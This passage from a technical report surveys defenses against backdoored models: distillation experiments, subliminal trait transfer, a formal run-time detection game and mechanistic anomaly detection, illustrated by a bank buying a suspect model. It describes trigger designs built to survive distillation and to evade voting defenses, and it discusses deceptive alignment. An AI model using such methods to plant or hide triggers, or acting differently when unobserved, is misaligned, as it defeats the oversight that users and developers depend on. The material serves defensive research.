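Matching BERT's output probabilities contributed little. On the film reviews with the inserted sentence, 84.3% of attacks on LLaMA3 still succeeded when Zhao and colleagues dropped the matching of internal vectors, compared with 5.4% when they dropped the matching of output probabilities instead. Because the method relies on internal vectors, it needs white-box access, as well as clean labels and a small model that the bank trusts.

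Both methods are guided forms of fine-tuning, and Snoogle's weights are still the starting point.

### Tests with a fresh student

Distillation into a clean student removes ordinary image backdoors almost completely. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted four standard backdoors in ImageNet classifiers and distilled each classifier into a smaller network using clean images. The attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time in the teachers, but less than 1% of the time in every student.

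They then built a backdoor to survive the process. Their method searches the training images for a pattern that many of them already share, such as similar colors in a 4 × 4 patch in the bottom right corner. It gives the images with that pattern the attacker's label and changes no pixels. To attack, the maker pastes the pattern into any image. Clean images contain the pattern too, so the teacher mislabels them during distillation and the student learns the rule from those labels. The attack succeeded on the students 95% to 99% of the time. Success fell to zero when the distillation images left out the attacker's target class, but a bank couldn't leave out "approve" if that were the target. *BackWeak* (2025) reports another image backdoor, with a faint trigger, that reliably passes to students under three kinds of distillation.

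The pattern is similar for language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2 on clean instructions. In every student model, the trigger worked at most 5.7% of the time. Triggers such as the phrase "Current year: 2024" or any mention of OpenAI were rare or absent in the instructions.

De Muri and colleagues then made a trigger out of three common words. The three words almost never occur together in clean text, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word alone slightly raises the probability of the attacker's behavior, and a student that copies the teacher's probabilities learns the association. In one test, the trigger made a Llama 2 teacher answer in French 89.8% of the time. A Mistral student, from a different developer, answered in French on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of ordinary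 ones. The attacker has to guess which data the defender will use, but a rough guess can be enough, because a trigger designed for one public dataset often worked on others. Designing the trigger for several datasets at once sometimes made it stronger.

These students learned from logits, the scores that give the probability of every possible next token. A bank could instead train a student on only the text of the teacher's answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using a common-word trigger that makes the model refuse a request. The figures are refusal rates on triggered prompts.

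| Student | Teacher | Student trained on text | Student trained on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 100.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Most of these results come from a single training run, but the gap is large and appears in all four students. A defender worried about backdoors should therefore distill from text, even though logits carry more information per query.

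Distilling on text offers much less protection if some prompts contain the whole trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, used the rare string "tq" as a trigger for refusal and distilled on 3,000 prompts. When no prompt contained the string, no student learned to respond to it. When 150 prompts ended with it, Qwen students refused 95% of triggered requests after training on text and logits, and 62% after training on text alone. With 60 such prompts, the backdoor didn't transfer. The supplier of the prompts therefore matters as much as the supplier of the model. In the Llama and Gemma families, 150 poisoned examples planted the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, used poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a student whose teacher was clean.

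A student model that picks up a backdoor may look safer than before. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a clean student learned harmful behavior from a backdoored teacher and prompts containing the trigger, but also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger.

A bank that collects its own prompts can keep a string like "tq" out of them, but it can't exclude a trigger that is part of a subject the student needs to learn. If the backdoor fires on questions about a particular ministry, and the bank wants a student that can answer them, it has to include such questions, and the student will copy the backdoored answers.

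### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the prompts are clean and the teacher's answers look harmless. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this effect, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025 and called subliminal learning. A teacher told to love owls continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists often came to name the owl as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same pretrained base model.

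A short calculation shows why the trait can pass between models that start from the same weights. If Δ is the weight change that gave the teacher its preference for owls, it shifts the teacher's outputs on any given input by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes one small gradient step toward those outputs, using squared error, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So the student moves toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument fails.

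The same calculation suggests that a well-hidden backdoor is hard to pass on this way. Let b be the part of Δ that holds the backdoor. If b doesn't affect the outputs on clean inputs, then Jb = 0, and the student's step has no overlap with b. This fits the results of Mansurov and colleagues, whose refusal backdoors did not pass through the text of number lists, although skill at a science test did. A small Qwen student scored 56.3% on the test after training on lists from a teacher that had been trained for it, and 47.4% after training on lists from one that had not.

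Later work found that a preference can sometimes pass from teacher to student without a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists generated by teachers that favored a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favored the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), lists from an OLMo teacher did not transfer any of three animal preferences to a Qwen student. Using a base model unrelated to the suspect model therefore greatly reduces the risk of transfer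 but does not eliminate it.

The training method also matters. Training a LoRA add-on takes less compute than full fine-tuning but is riskier. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, a student named the teacher's favorite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after training with the smallest add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it with full fine-tuning, and Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthened it.

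Screening the teacher's answers is not a reliable remedy. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model picked up its teacher's preference for dolphins from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and about as strongly from text that contradicted the preference. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model.

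### The cost, and when to leave the suspect model out

The experiments above needed little data and compute. Sumit and colleagues collected 3,000 answers of at most 128 tokens each, or no more than 384,000 tokens per student, and all their work took about 300 hours on single graphics cards. But their students answered only 37% to 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 55% to 64% for the teachers. Sumit and colleagues attribute the drop to the students' smaller size. The students' knowledge came mostly from their own pretraining, which 3,000 answers could hardly replace.

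Transferring a substantial skill would take far more. Suppose the bank wants a billion tokens, or two million answers of 500 tokens. The teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, and the student has 8 billion. By the usual rules of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six. Generating the answers then takes about 10²¹ operations and training the student takes about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the teacher does about 95% of the computation. At a price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $10,000.

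All this assumes a trusted base model. Pretraining one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, nearly 700 times as many as the distillation, so a bank that has to do this saves little by distilling. If the bank already has a trusted base, it should first test how well that model performs without Snoogle's help.

In image experiments, how much a teacher helps depends on the amount of labeled data. Lee and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet after 90 passes through the data with the full set of true labels, and 70.5% after 100 passes learning from a larger clean teacher that itself scored 76.7%. The teacher therefore added less than one percentage point. A teacher can help much more when few labels are available. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images reached 61.2%, while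 fine-tuning a backdoored model on the same images gave 81.2%.

Distillation needs inputs but not labels, so it suits a bank with many past applications and few records of who repaid. For language models, Sumit and colleagues recommend training one more student on the same prompts without the suspect teacher. They do this to find out where a backdoor came from, but comparing the two students also measures what the teacher contributes. If they perform about equally well, the bank can discard Snoogle's model. If the task is easy to relearn, the bank may also be able to expose a trigger, since relearning plus voting provably does so for some classes of functions.

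The suspect model is hardest to replace when it has a skill that no trusted model has and that the bank lacks the data to teach. The bank is then also least able to check the answers it uses to train the student. If Snoogle has built errors into the model's ordinary answers, the student will learn them along with the skill, even if no trigger appears.

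## When a triggering input can be recognized: a formal game

Smoothing, self-correction, retraining and distillation all try to make a backdoor harmless without finding out whether it exists. A bank that has to keep Snoogle's model could also check each application as it arrives and set aside the model's answer if the application seems to be a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when this kind of run-time detection can succeed. They call a class of functions defendable if a defender with white-box access can recognize a randomly chosen trigger.

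By judging a live application, the bank also avoids having to search for a trigger, which can be extremely hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether an image classifier has a trigger in the form of a patch of fixed pixel values that forces a chosen label, whatever the rest of the image contains. For ReLU networks this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. It is probably harder, because someone who guessed the right patch would still have to check that it works on every possible image.

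### The rules

The game uses functions that take an n-bit input and output yes or no. Both players know which class F the functions come from, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
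4. A coin flip decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts the ordinary pair or rejects the backdoored one, and also if f* breaks the rule in step 3.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

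In the bank example, Snoogle starts with an honest model, learns which applicant is going to pay, and delivers a model altered for that applicant. The bank can read the whole model and draw as many random applications as it likes, but it has to label them with the model it received, so it has no labels it knows are correct. It also can't recognize the trigger from the application alone, because x and x* come from the same distribution. It therefore has to find something odd in how this model treats this application.

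*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's companion essay to the paper, suggests reading a longer output one bit at a time, which makes the restriction to yes-or-no answers less limiting.

### Why chance picks the trigger, and when

An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for two functions in the class that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was the altered version.

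Choosing the trigger at random doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If every input is equally likely and the attacker knows the trigger x*, it can choose an original function that returns 1 only at x* and a backdoored version that returns 1 only at some other random input x′. The two functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs.

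In both the honest and the backdoored case, the defender now gets an indicator function for a random point, together with an unrelated random input. No method can distinguish the two cases better than guessing, even with unlimited time. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor instead of inserting one, since the original function treated x* as special.

With the moves in the proper order, the same class is easy to defend. The attacker first commits to a function that outputs 1 only at some point a. Then x* is drawn at random, and it is almost certainly not a. The original function outputs 0 at x*, so the backdoored function must output 1 there, and only one function in the class does. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it received. This wrongly rejects an honest pair with probability 1/2ⁿ.

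### How much a class can express

The answer to the general question depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how freely its functions can label inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes and no to them, some function in the class gives those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

The rule "approve if income exceeds a threshold", with the threshold left open, has a VC dimension of 1. A single applicant can get either answer, depending on the threshold, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. A rule that adds up 99 weighted yes-or-no facts and compares the total with a threshold has a VC dimension of 100.

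VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that m − 1 random labeled examples are enough to predict the function's value on a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension.

If a class of functions can label a set of d inputs arbitrarily, its functions can treat any of those inputs as an exception, and a planted exception looks like any other. A small VC dimension limits how many arbitrary exceptions a function can have, and a defender can work out what its output on an input should have been from its other outputs.

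### Relearning and voting

The main theorem of Christiano and colleagues makes this exact. Leaving computing time aside, the best confidence any defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". As the VC dimension grows, the confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The defense that achieves this adapts a method that Hanneke and colleagues used in 2022 against poisoned training data:

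1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with the suspect function.
2. Learn a new function from these examples alone, and record its answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat r times with fresh inputs.
4. Reject if more than half of the relearned copies disagree with the suspect function on that input.

A larger sample makes each copy more accurate but is also more likely to include an input on which Snoogle altered the answer. The proof uses a sample size m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including such an input below one in five.

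Suppose the model is the linear rule with VC dimension 100, and Snoogle altered its answers on one input in a million. Each copy then learns from 200,000 examples. If none of a copy's examples has an altered answer, the copy gets a random input wrong with probability at most 100/200,000, or 0.05%.

If the bank holds an honest model, it raises a false alarm only when more than half of the copies are wrong. Since 0.05% of votes are wrong on average, this happens at most 0.1% of the time. If the bank holds the backdoored model, the vote fails only if altered examples misled at least a quarter of the copies or at least a quarter made an ordinary learning error. With r copies, the chance of the first is at most e^(−r/200), which is 0.005% for 2,000 copies. The chance of the second is at most 0.2%. Averaged over the two cases, the bank's failure rate is at most about 0.15%.

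More votes wouldn't reduce that figure much. They average out errors from unlucky samples, but all the copies go wrong in the same way on an input that is hard to learn.

No other method could improve on it by more than a factor of about 30. The attacker can choose a distribution concentrated on a set that the class shatters, assign the labels by coin flips, and then reverse the trigger's label. The reversed label is as random as the others and so doesn't reveal the trigger, which means that for these numbers every method fails at least 0.005% of the time.

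The method uses 2,000 × 200,000 = 400 million random applications. These need no labels, and the bank can reuse the copies for later applicants, but few banks ever receive that many.

Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defender who can get such a guarantee without relearning. This defender draws a function h at random from the neighborhood of the suspect function and rejects the input if the two disagree on it. The probability of drawing h is proportional to P(h) · e^(−mΔ), where P is a distribution chosen in advance and Δ is the share of inputs on which h and the suspect function disagree. Because f and f* are so close, switching the center of the draw from one to the other changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. So if functions drawn near the original rarely err on a random input, functions drawn near the backdoored version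 will usually give the original's answer at the trigger.

This guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the method may take less compute in practice, because a defender could approximate the draw by adding Gaussian noise to the model's weights, without training anything from scratch. This resembles the vote among copies with noisy weights that He and colleagues used for text classifiers.

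### What the condition demands of a neural network

The Alignment Research Center estimates that the VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters. The table shows the bounds from the proof for classes of three sizes.

| VC dimension | Altered share at which 99% confidence is guaranteed | Examples per relearned copy | Altered share at which guessing is the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
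| 100 | 1 in 150,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 12 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1 in 8 billion |

The last row corresponds to a model the size of a small language model. If each example were 500 tokens long, training one copy would take 80 times the 15 trillion tokens on which such a model might be pretrained, and the vote requires more than a thousand copies. The learning procedure in the proof also runs in exponential time, so a real defender would have to use ordinary training instead, which would lose the guarantee.

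The backdoor may well alter a small enough share of inputs. If Snoogle's trigger is a random string of 64 bits, it appears by chance on one input in 18 quintillion, far below the threshold for 8 billion parameters. In this theory, rarer triggers are easier to catch, so an attacker who knows the theorem can make the trigger more common. A backdoor that affects one input in a billion would never show up in an accuracy test, but for a class with a VC dimension of 8 billion, it is well outside the range where any defense is guaranteed to beat guessing.

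The table describes the worst case, in which the attacker also chooses the distribution of inputs. In practice, neural networks learn from far fewer examples than VC bounds require. The Alignment Research Center points out that a defense based on learning would also benefit from this gap between theory and practice. Experiments would have to measure how much.

### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if some polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial. Every class that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm for relearning.

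A class of functions can be defendable against backdoors even if no efficient algorithm can learn its functions from examples. One such class consists of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are set by independent coin flips. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function close to the original, and the defender can accept every input.

That defense wins only because no attack exists, but a small change makes attacks possible. If each function has one exception, written into its description as a special input and its output, the attacker can always plant a backdoor. The defender can read the description and check whether the input is the special one, while the class remains impossible to learn. However, storing the tables takes exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a compact version exists, which replaces the tables with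 pseudorandom functions (keyed functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones).

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for general programs. The attacker needs to change the answer on only one input, x*, out of 2ⁿ. The original function is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom function with a secret key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The attacker then writes a wrong answer for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

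The proof compares the original and backdoored programs with a third, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for x*. The third program computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third program differs from the backdoored one only in its answer for x*, and someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell which answer is right. A polynomial-time defender can therefore do at most negligibly better than guessing.

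A defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game, because one input in 2ⁿ is far below the threshold for programs of polynomial size. The computational obstacle also disappears if the defender has the original key, which lets it compute the right answer at x* in a single step.

Neural networks can express essentially the same functions as these programs, so no efficient method can protect every network a maker might deliver. But the honest program in this construction is also obfuscated, as in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, so a bank could refuse any model that contains obfuscated circuits.

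### Looking at how the model reached its answer

Decision trees allow a much faster defense than relearning. A tree's yes-or-no questions lead each input to a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and counts the distinct questions on its path. The defender rejects the input if 2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s, where depth is that count and s is the maximum number of leaves allowed.

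Suppose trees have up to 1,000 leaves and the bank accepts a 1% chance of error. The bank then rejects any input that reaches a leaf 17 or more questions deep, because such a leaf receives no more than one input in 100,000. It rarely rejects an input to an honest tree, since even 1,000 such leaves would together receive at most 1% of inputs.

A backdoored tree sets off the alarm almost every time. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs can make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If the trigger's path has 10 questions in the original tree and k in the altered one, they make up at least 2^(−(10+k)) of the total. The theorem requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in 10 billion here, so the trigger's path in the altered tree must have at least 24 questions.

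This requires no random samples and no more time than using the tree normally. Its weak point is that it assumes the inputs are evenly spread. Real loan applications are not, and when answers are correlated, many applicants may still follow a long path.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if, like this one, it examines how the function produced its answer. Practical detectors apply the same idea to neural networks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, tests whether examples the defender trusts can account for a network's answer.

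Mechanistic defenses can fail even on very simple functions. A natural plan for a logical formula is to watch each of its AND and OR gates and raise an alarm when a gate receives a combination of values that would be rare for a random input. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this plan. Let the original function be "xₙ and xₙ₋₁", and let the backdoored one be

(x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ₋₁) or (xₙ and xₙ₋₁).

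The two differ only when xₙ is 0 and every other variable is 1. The backdoor is easy to spot when written this way, because the first bracket is true for only one in every 2^(n−1) inputs.

Read rewrote the formula as a chain. For four variables it is

((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃,

where two symbols side by side mean "and". This gives the same answers as before. But now each link in the chain is true whenever x₄ and one other variable are both 1, which happens for a quarter of random inputs. In a chain of any length, every gate receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. On the trigger, each gate sees something ordinary, and only the sequence as a whole is rare.

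A defender could try to rewrite a formula into a more revealing form before watching its gates. The obfuscation result rules out any efficient method of this kind for general programs. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defense exists for formulas. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, formulas cannot be learned efficiently, so an efficient defense could not rely on relearning them.

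### Comparison with self-correction

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed their theory of self-correction at about the same time. It makes nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input | Chance | The attacker |
| Who picks the distribution and the true rule | The attacker | Nature |
| Must the true rule belong to the assumed class? | Yes, exactly | Only approximately; labels may be noisy |
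| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Trusted labels | None | Some methods use them |
| Success | Telling whether the input is a trigger | Giving an answer that hardly depends on the suspect model |

The standards of success for run-time detection and self-correction are closer than they look. When answers are yes or no, a defender who recognizes a trigger also knows the original function's answer, because it is the opposite of the one the model gave. Run-time detection in this game therefore amounts to recovering the original function's answer exactly. Self-correction aims only for an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker can barely influence.

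The more important difference for a user is who picks the input. A tax authority that fears a secret list of favored people faces an attacker who picks inputs in advance, and the game offers no guarantee in that case. Self-correction does offer one if the correct answers follow one of the few simple rules that the method can handle.

Snoogle's business is an intermediate case. Its customers arrive by chance, but Snoogle tells them how to alter their applications. If Snoogle draws its secret digits at random, and the last digits of ordinary applications are evenly spread, then an altered application looks like a random one and the relearning theorem applies. The theorem may still be of no use, because three secret digits would occur by chance on one application in 1,000, and at that rate the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing once the VC dimension exceeds 33.

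Snoogle could also choose its triggers by training copies of its honest model and looking for applications on which most copies give the wrong answer. If it planted the backdoor there, the altered model would agree with the bank's vote. In the earlier example, at most 0.1% of applications would be suitable, but Snoogle needs only a few.

The first open question Alam and Saalmann list is which mathematical structure a defense needs. Both theories also assume a single right answer.

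Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a related result for tasks with many valid answers. They compare a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who also computes after seeing the attacker's questions. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which the second defender withstands attackers with about as much computing power as went into training, while no fixed model trained on the same budget withstands even much weaker attackers. The attacks are adversarial inputs to an honestly trained model, so the theorem offers no protection against Snoogle. It does show that moving after the attacker can be an advantage, which a run-time defender also has.

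### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors mainly because they were worried about a different problem, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might learn to behave cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when they are absent. In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Run-time detection would be enough for this problem, because developers can monitor a system while it is in use.

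The theorem gives some reason for optimism. If the deceptive model behaved differently from the cooperative one on much more than 1/d of training inputs, the bad behavior would show up often in training, which would correct it. The Alignment Research Center concludes that ε is probably small enough for a defense to be statistically possible, assuming that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

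The analogy to deceptive models is flawed because the game's trigger is random, whereas the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Relearning works in the game because fresh samples are likely to miss a randomly chosen trigger and because the relearned copies are honest. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it might also produce deceptive copies, which would vote with the original. Christiano and colleagues therefore find learning-based defenses unsatisfying against deceptive models.

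They have more hope for mechanistic defenses. Whatever part of the model detects that training is over should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, and a defense might be able to flag that. This hope rests on few examples, and decision trees are very different from language models. The obfuscation result is also a reason for caution. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated program, but trained networks are already hard for people to understand.

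Developers have a record of how training went, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues compare having this record to holding the unpunctured key. A bank that buys a finished model from Snoogle does not have the record.

The Alignment Research Center proposes several changes to the game that might bring it closer to the real problem. One would give the defender a full trace of the attacker's computation, as if the defender had observed the training run. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The game could also limit the attacker's computing power, or require the original function to be learned from a dataset.

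## Flagging unusual activations

A bank that uses a neural network to assess applications can record the network's activations on each one and compare them with its activations on applications the bank considers normal. This is the usual form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process.

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in which Paul Christiano described joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the essay's main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a fake, the model predicts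 the same picture for a different reason. Christiano proposed finding the normal reason from cases without tampering, then testing whether it also explains the prediction on a new input.

Whether an input is an anomaly in this sense depends on how the model reaches its output, not on how unusual the input looks. The model may score a 95-year-old applicant with three mortgages in the ordinary way. An application with Snoogle's secret digits is an anomaly even though it looks ordinary, because the model approves it for a different reason.

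Ordinary backdoor detectors usually assume that a trigger is a rare word or a pattern in the input, but mechanistic anomaly detection does not, as Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

ARC wanted to explain the model's behavior in terms of its weights, but in 2022 it did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation. Practical detectors instead use a weaker, statistical test. They treat activations far from the normal range as a sign that the model is behaving as it does for an unusual reason.

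### From a trusted set to an alarm

The standard procedure requires white-box access:

1. Collect a trusted set, which consists of examples on which the defender accepts the model's behavior as normal.
2. Run the model on these examples and record its activations, often at the last token of the prompt.
3. Fit a statistical description of the recorded activations.
4. Score each new input by how far its activations lie from that description.
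5. Choose a threshold, usually from the scores of trusted examples.
6. If a new input exceeds the threshold, withhold the model's answer or send the case to a reviewer.

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives as

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of activations, μ is their mean on the trusted set, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

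The formula can flag a rare combination of values that are each ordinary by themselves. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An input that moves both to 2 has a distance of about 2.1. An input that moves one to 2 and the other to −2 has a distance of about 8.9.

A layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations, and a few hundred examples cannot determine all the correlations among them. Σ then has no inverse, so defenders usually add a small constant to its diagonal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) avoids most of the problem by ignoring correlations within a layer. Its method measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next, reduces each change to one score, and applies the Mahalanobis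 formula to the resulting 28 to 48 scores.

They scored each of 200 clean examples with a description fitted to the others, then set the threshold to flag 10% of them. When an input's score exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe standard message before the model writes anything. They tested 56 combinations of model, task and attack. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of triggered prompts got through, depending on the model. These averages exclude two combinations in which the model also misbehaved on clean prompts and about 77% of attacks succeeded. The detector also blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts, more than the intended 10%.

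*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a stricter way to set a threshold. The defender ranks the scores of clean examples and picks one as the threshold, so that the actual false alarm rate stays within a chosen limit with high confidence. A lower limit requires more clean examples. If the bank uses the highest of 299 clean scores, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of clean applications will exceed it. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million clean examples. The method assumes that live applications come from the same distribution as the clean examples.

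### Layers, features and batches

The defender has to decide which layers to watch. Min and colleagues found the signs of a backdoor in the middle layers of Llama-3 and in the late layers of Gemma-2 and Qwen. A bank that has never seen a trigger can't know which layer is best, so Min and colleagues combine all the layers into one score. Combining them can weaken a signal that appears in only a few layers. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, a single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The combined score still missed 10% of the triggered prompts for that backdoor.

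The defender also has to choose which quantities, or features, the detector examines. These can be raw activations, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or attributions, which estimate how much the answer would change if some part of the network behaved as it does on average. All of these are calculated from the input and the weights, which a defender with white-box access already has, so they add no new information and can only make the relevant information easier to find.

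A detector can judge each input by itself or wait for a batch, which Johnston and colleagues call the online and offline settings. A bank needs an online detector to stop the first fraudulent loan. If it can tolerate some fraud while it improves its defenses, it can instead collect a month's applications and look for a group with similar, unusual activations. The batch method that worked best in their tests, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the batch varies most and gives extra weight to distance along it. This helps when many triggered inputs use the same mechanism, but a single trigger among a million clean inputs would hardly affect the direction.

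### The quirky-model experiments

Johnston and colleagues tested these choices on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned to answer questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice or a similar character, and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob or a character like him. The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the anomaly can't be defined as a wrong answer.

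In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt included the name Alice and every anomalous one included Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, reported a mean AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could reach that score just by identifying which name was present. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in each group. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names, while the test set contained hard questions with the other twelve names from each group. A good detector had to flag the unreliable rule without flagging unfamiliar names or harder questions. This task was usually harder than the original.

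The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbors are. Probe shift measures how easily changes inside the network cause errors in a simple classifier trained to predict the network's answers.

| Features and score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |
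| Activations, local outlier factor | Single input | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Single input | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Single input | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Single input | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, number of features never active on the trusted set | Single input | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Effect of rephrasing the prompt | Single input | 0.506 | Not reported |

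The averages hide large differences between tasks. Here "mean" is the average score across detectors, and "best" is the highest score any detector reached.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
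| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

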